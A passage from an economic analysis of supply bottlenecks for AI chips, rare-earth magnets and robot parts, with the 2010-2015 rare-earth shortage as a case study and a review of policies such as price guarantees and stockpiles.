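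Experience also gives the established company an advantage. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. If a refinery's costs fell in the same way, a company that had produced 64 times as much as a newcomer (six doublings) would produce each kilogram at 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the newcomer's cost. Real gaps are usually smaller because newcomers can hire experienced engineers and buy better machines. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*, mineral refineries outside the leading countries cost 50% more to run and from 20% to over 150% more to build.

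An established company can also push the price down once a rival has built a plant. Suppose it produces a metal for $50 a kilogram, while a new plant needs $75 a kilogram to cover its running costs and another $25 to repay its loans. At a shortage price of $200, the new plant looks very profitable. When it opens, the older company raises output until the price falls to $70. The new plant loses money on every kilogram and closes, while the older company still makes $20 a kilogram. Lenders who expect this won't finance the plant.

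While the low price lasts, buyers gain and the older company gives up profit to keep its control over supply. A government that values control more than income may think this worthwhile, particularly in a market as small as the one for magnets.

### The rare-earth shortage of 2010 to 2015

In 2010, China mined about 97% of the world's rare earths and cut its export quota by about 40%. That September, a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near disputed islands, and Japan detained its captain. Shipments to Japan then stopped for about two months, though Beijing denied imposing an embargo. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that world prices rose 10- to 45-fold.

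Investors responded as Catalini's argument predicts. The American company Molycorp owned Mountain Pass, a California mine that had met most of the world's demand in the 1980s and stopped mining in 2002. Molycorp sold shares to the public in 2010 and announced an expensive upgrade in June 2011, at the precise moment prices collapsed, according to High Country News. A ton of lanthanum, one of the more common rare earths, cost about $100,000 in 2011 and $8,000 in 2015, according to *‘Sick industry’ struggles to take on China* (Quiñones, 2015). Molycorp spent over $1 billion on a plant that it hoped would process 40,000 tons a year, but it never came close to that amount. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2015 with $1.7 billion of debt (*Molycorp -- sole U.S. rare earth producer -- files for bankruptcy*, Los Angeles Times, 2015) and then closed the mine.

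The evidence doesn't establish that this was a Chinese plan to ruin a competitor. Molycorp blamed illegal Chinese mines, whose operators ignored environmental rules and often sold at half the cost of legitimate production. China also relaxed its export restrictions in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Anthony Marchese, who was trying to open a rival mine in Texas, told Quiñones that Molycorp's plant was too big, far over budget and still didn't work very well. Whatever the cause, investors considering another mine would have seen what happened to Molycorp.

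Customers had meanwhile learned to use smaller amounts of rare earths. Cheap LED lamps replaced fluorescent ones, which need much more, and Siemens began designing wind turbines without dysprosium. Japan's total demand fell to 30% below its 2010 level, according to the IEA. This weakened China's hold on the market, but it also left the new mines with fewer customers. Jon Hykawy, an analyst quoted by Quiñones, thought some of the lost demand would never return.

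Alfaro and colleagues found that patents for using rare earths more efficiently surged outside China after 2010, and that industries that depended heavily on rare earths increased their exports faster than other industries in the same countries. They calculate that innovation prevented almost all of the harm that China's export restrictions would otherwise have done to other countries. *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* likewise concludes that market adjustments limited the damage to Japan.

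The calculation rests on an economic model, and the boom in electronics and electric cars that began just after the restrictions may explain some of the exports. The adaptation was also limited, since carmakers were still stopping production lines in 2025 for lack of magnets.

Prices fell a long way from their peak but stayed above their level before the crisis, which would reconcile the account of a collapse in 2011 with Alfaro and colleagues' statement that prices stayed high for about five years. A Ford engineer told Quiñones in June 2015 that prices were still two or three times their pre-crisis level.

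### What Japan's money bought

The Australian company Lynas survived the same fall in prices with Japanese help. In 2011 a Japanese government agency and the trading house Sojitz provided Lynas with $250 million in loans and equity in return for long-term supplies, according to The New York Times' *How Japan Built a Rare-Earth Supply Chain Without China* (2025). Lynas mined in Australia and refined in Malaysia, where protests and lawsuits over radioactive waste delayed the refinery for months. The first large shipments reached Japan in 2012.

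Lynas's Japanese lenders extended its loan to 2030 on easier terms, according to *Japan secures rare earth supply for longer through Lynas funding*. Kitco News' *Rare earths producer Lynas secures A$200M from Japanese govt* (2023) reports that they put in another A$200 million that year and gave up $11.5 million of interest from 2016. Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from 90% or more to between 60% and 70%, but Sojitz's chief executive said that Lynas could not close the cost gap with Chinese refineries and needed public support.

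That support also gave Japan first claim on a scarce supply. In March 2026 Lynas agreed to reserve 75% of its heavy rare earths, the group that includes dysprosium and terbium, for Japanese buyers, according to Caixin's *After China Curbs, Japan Secures 75% of Lynas’ Heavy Rare Earths* (2026). Buyers elsewhere, such as a robot maker in Brazil, would have to compete for the remaining quarter.

Mountain Pass also reopened, soon after a group that included a Chinese company bought the mine for $20.5 million in 2017 and began running it as MP Materials. Like the railway tracks, the mine could still be used after its original investors were gone. But for years, MP got most of its revenue from selling ore concentrate to China for refining.

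New supply loosened China's hold on mining but did little to weaken its hold on the later stages. China mined 270,000 metric tons of rare earths in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), or about 69% of the 390,000 tons that the US Geological Survey estimates for world output. But China's share of the strongest type of magnet rose from around 50% in 2005 to 94% in 2024, so magnet buyers outside China had less choice after the crisis than before it.

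In this episode, the bottleneck's extraordinary profits were mostly gone within a couple of years, but the power to refuse supply was still there in April 2025, almost fifteen years after the trawler incident.

### New suppliers since 2025

The table lists some of the main new sources of supply. The volumes for Google, Huawei, MP Materials and Niron are plans or upper limits.

| New supply | Volume and date | What buyers may still have trouble getting |
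|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU chips for Anthropic | Up to 1 million, agreed October 2025 | Capacity at TSMC, memory |
| Amazon's Trainium2 chips | Nearly 500,000 in one project by October 2025 | Capacity at TSMC, memory |
| Huawei's Ascend 910C chips | About 600,000 planned for 2026 | Advanced Chinese fab capacity, memory |
| Neo Performance Materials, magnets in Estonia | 2,000 tonnes a year at first, opened September 2025 | Heavy rare earths |
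| MP Materials, magnets in Texas | 10,000 tonnes a year, from 2028 | Heavy rare earths, specialized equipment |
| Niron Magnetics, magnets without rare earths in Minnesota | 1,500 tonnes a year, from 2027 | Proof that they suit demanding motors |

Rich companies can enter chip design fairly quickly. Google and Amazon developed their own accelerators partly to avoid Nvidia's prices, and AMD agreed in October 2025 to supply OpenAI with chips that would draw a total of six gigawatts. Google, Amazon and AMD have weakened Nvidia's hold over the largest laboratories, but Nvidia's revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 was still about double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua. All three also rely on TSMC to make their chips and need the same scarce memory as Nvidia, so they compete with it for a limited supply of parts as well as for customers. Small buyers gain less from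 Google's chips than from AMD's, because they mostly have to rent Google's chips from Google.

Huawei has moved further from the existing supply chain, because its chips come largely from the Chinese foundry SMIC, which has no extreme ultraviolet machines. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to double its output of the 910C the following year. American export controls helped Huawei by protecting its home market. A company that keeps selling can undercut a new rival, as in the refinery example, but Nvidia couldn't undercut Huawei with chips it wasn't allowed to sell. Molycorp had no such protection, because Chinese rare earths were soon cheap and available again.

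Beijing's short suspensions of its magnet rules may hurt new suppliers more than a lasting ban would, because buyers can go back to cheap Chinese magnets.

#### Robot joints

Robot makers outside China may soon have more choice of joints too. Lin (2026), in *US humanoid supply chains pivot away from China*, reports that Taiwanese manufacturers are moving from making individual parts to making complete actuator modules. Taiwan has long made precision screws and bearings for factory machinery, so its companies already have much of the skill they need. A standard module would fill the gap McKinsey found in the market for finished joints. Robot makers will still need to test these joints for a long time, and the joints' motors will probably still contain magnets from China.

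#### Magnets and the stages before them

The IEA expects announced projects outside China to yield over 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year from mines by 2035, but less than 40,000 tonnes from refineries and only about 18,000 in metals, alloys and magnets. Investors have found mines easier to finance than the later stages, as they did after 2010. Rare earth refining became slightly less concentrated between 2023 and 2025, but it was an exception. Across the main energy minerals, the largest refining country's average share rose from 68% in 2020 to 70% in 2025, even though governments had talked about the danger of concentration for years.

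An old plant can restart sooner than a new one can open. The Belgian chemical company Solvay stopped separating rare earths at La Rochelle in France in the 2000s. It resumed after China's restrictions of April 2025, and by August 2026 it was also separating heavy rare earths, according to *US faces new pressure to build weapons without China's rare earth magnets* (Tang, Funk and Ngowi, 2026). The American start-up Phoenix Tailings, by contrast, can make only about 200 kilograms a year of samarium metal, which is used in missile magnets, and hopes to reach 120 tons in 2027 or 2028. Its new factory, built with a $500 million loan from the Pentagon, will take 14 to 18 months to complete.

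Some of this investment may be outpacing demand. Industrial Info Resources' *Slow Market for U.S. Rare-Earth Magnets Sends Players Abroad* counts more than $5.8 billion of active and proposed magnet projects in the United States, but its title describes a weak market. *Lynas expands global footprint, eyes new rare earths supply deals* (Smith, 2026) reports that Lynas is also planning an American magnet plant and has signed a deal with a South Korean company for one in Malaysia.

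When a buyer adds a supplier in another country, that country's government may be able to block supply. In July 2026, Malaysia said it would review a $96 million contract under which Lynas's refinery there would supply the US Department of Defense, according to *Lynas, South Korean magnet maker sign deal for Malaysia factory* (2026). A buyer with both Chinese and Malaysian suppliers is still much safer than a buyer with only one, even though either government can refuse supply.

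#### Motors without rare earths

A motor doesn't need permanent magnets if coils in its rotor create the magnetic field. BMW has sold electric cars with such motors for several years, and Tesla said in March 2023 that its next car motor would use no rare earths. The coils need their own electric current and make the motor larger, which matters little in a car but a lot in a robot's arm.

Ferrite, the cheap ceramic used in fridge magnets, avoids rare earths too, but it stores only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as the best neodymium magnets. Niron is starting with loudspeakers and other less demanding uses for its iron-nitrogen magnets. For robots, *grain boundary diffusion* is a more realistic way to save scarce material. It concentrates dysprosium at the edges of the magnet's crystals, where it helps most. But patents cover much of the method, and the IEA found only one equipment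 supplier outside China, which reportedly charges more than ten times the Chinese price.

### Does free software bring rivals sooner?

Free software could speed up entry by increasing the reward for making the scarce part. In the earlier example, the owners of the 30 robots earned almost nothing while the software was for sale, so nobody had a reason to build another. With free software, each robot earns 70.

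Suppose a new robot costs 20 to build. Makers will keep building until there are 80 robots and the price has fallen to 20, which raises users' surplus from 450 to 3,200. A software seller that wanted robot makers to expand would do best by charging 40, and the makers would then build only 40 robots. The income that hardware owners capture therefore pays for their competitors, so the sceptics' fourth premise, if it holds, helps to undermine their third.

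Extra demand from open software shortens a physical bottleneck only if low profits are keeping new suppliers out. For advanced chips, that mostly isn't the obstacle. Nvidia's profits were already enormous, and ASML still expects a shortage of its machines through 2028, so a little more demand from open models can't do much to speed up supply. Humanoid robots are different because factories still buy very few. Free software that made a humanoid useful in an ordinary factory could persuade car-parts companies to spend years learning to grind roller screws for the robots.

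Free software also makes a rival's product easier to develop. The designer of a new chip needs popular models to run well on it. Its own engineers can do that work for an open model, but they need the developer's cooperation for a closed one. That is how recent Chinese models came to run on Huawei's chips, and why llama.cpp supports so many kinds of hardware. Actuator makers can similarly test a new joint with an open robot model before any robot company agrees to buy the joint.

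But developers may do this work for the market leader first. The newsletter A Letter a Day says Nvidia is investing $26 billion in open-weight models, and Nvidia will naturally make them run well on its own chips. Companies also can't learn to grind screw threads or separate dysprosium from free software. It removes an obstacle for companies that design things, while the worst bottlenecks are in manufacturing and refining.

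### Policies on the physical side

**Shared public computing** gives people access to machines they could not afford. Azoulay and colleagues suggested sharing scarce assets to keep AI competitive, though they expected strong political opposition. The American government has offered researchers free computing through a pilot programme since January 2024, and Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Amazon's project for Anthropic had about ninety times as many chips, though each was less powerful.

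There is good evidence that publicly funded computers help scientists, but no evidence that they make chip supply less concentrated. Public buyers mostly order from Nvidia, and while chips are scarce, each one they buy leaves one fewer for somebody else. A government could place some orders with newer chipmakers, but its scientists might get worse machines.

**Guaranteed prices** address the problem that ruined Molycorp. Since October 2025 the Pentagon has paid MP Materials the difference whenever the market price of neodymium and praseodymium is below $110 a kilogram. The agreement also ended MP's sales of concentrate to China, according to Kitco's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025). In the first quarter of 2026, MP's mining and refining business reported adjusted earnings of $36.7 million, including $42.3 million in these payments (MP Materials,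 2026). Without the payments, it would have lost about $5.6 million. The guarantee is keeping production going, but nobody knows yet whether MP will ever manage without it.

Building grants may be cheaper than price support. The IEA calculates that price support raises a typical refinery's annual return by 2.4 percentage points for $18 million a year, while grants raise it by 1.3 points for $3.5 million, so each point costs nearly three times as much through price support. *Industrial Policy and Supply Chain Bottlenecks in Critical Minerals* (Bogmans, Cuadros-Bloch and colleagues, 2026) also finds that guaranteed prices work as well as building subsidies but cost governments more. It estimates that raising American self-sufficiency in refined rare earths from 10% to 25% by 2035 would cost 141% of a year's US market if the United States acted alone, or 96% if importing countries worked together.

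These results come from models, which may undervalue insurance against a price collapse. Molycorp managed to build its plant, and a grant would have reduced its debt but left it just as exposed when prices fell. A guarantee would have protected it from falling prices, but not from a plant that didn't work.

Governments can also make buyers pay by taxing imports up to a minimum price. Resources for the Future's *Critical Mineral Policies for Supply Chain Diversification and Price Hedging* points out that this raises costs for industries those governments want to encourage. The effect on robots would be small. China's magnet exports averaged about $52 a kilogram in 2024, so the 3.5 kilograms in a humanoid would cost about $180. Tripling the price would add about $360, or less than 1% of the $46,000 parts bill.

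**Stockpiles** make a supplier's refusal to sell less threatening, though they don't add new suppliers. The IEA estimates that storing a year's worth of vulnerable imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of around $200 million, and that China's full controls would put $6.5 trillion of production a year at risk. A year's stock would cover most of the time Phoenix Tailings needs to build its factory, but not the time needed to open a mine.

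Actual purchases have been modest. The American government planned to buy up to 450 tons of magnet material in the 2025 fiscal year, according to USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026). That would be enough for well over 100,000 humanoids if the armed forces didn't need it. The government has since launched Project Vault, a larger stockpile for manufacturers. No government has yet relied on a large magnet stockpile through a long cutoff, so the case for one is based on calculations. Chips are harder to stockpile because they lose value quickly as better ones appear.

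Conditions on mergers can stop a company from buying control of a bottleneck, but they don't add capacity. After Nvidia abandoned its purchase of Arm, its competitors still had an independent supplier of processor designs. No condition required Amazon to keep selling Kiva's robots after it bought the company, but retailers still found replacements.

Promises to keep supplying customers can also conflict with another government's rules. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China's regulator approved the purchase on condition that Nvidia continued to supply the Chinese market on fair terms. The US government later banned many of those sales, and in September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antitrust law. A promise to treat every chipmaker equally on Hugging Face would be easier to keep, since it concerns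 a website. It would protect access to the models but would not make chips less scarce.
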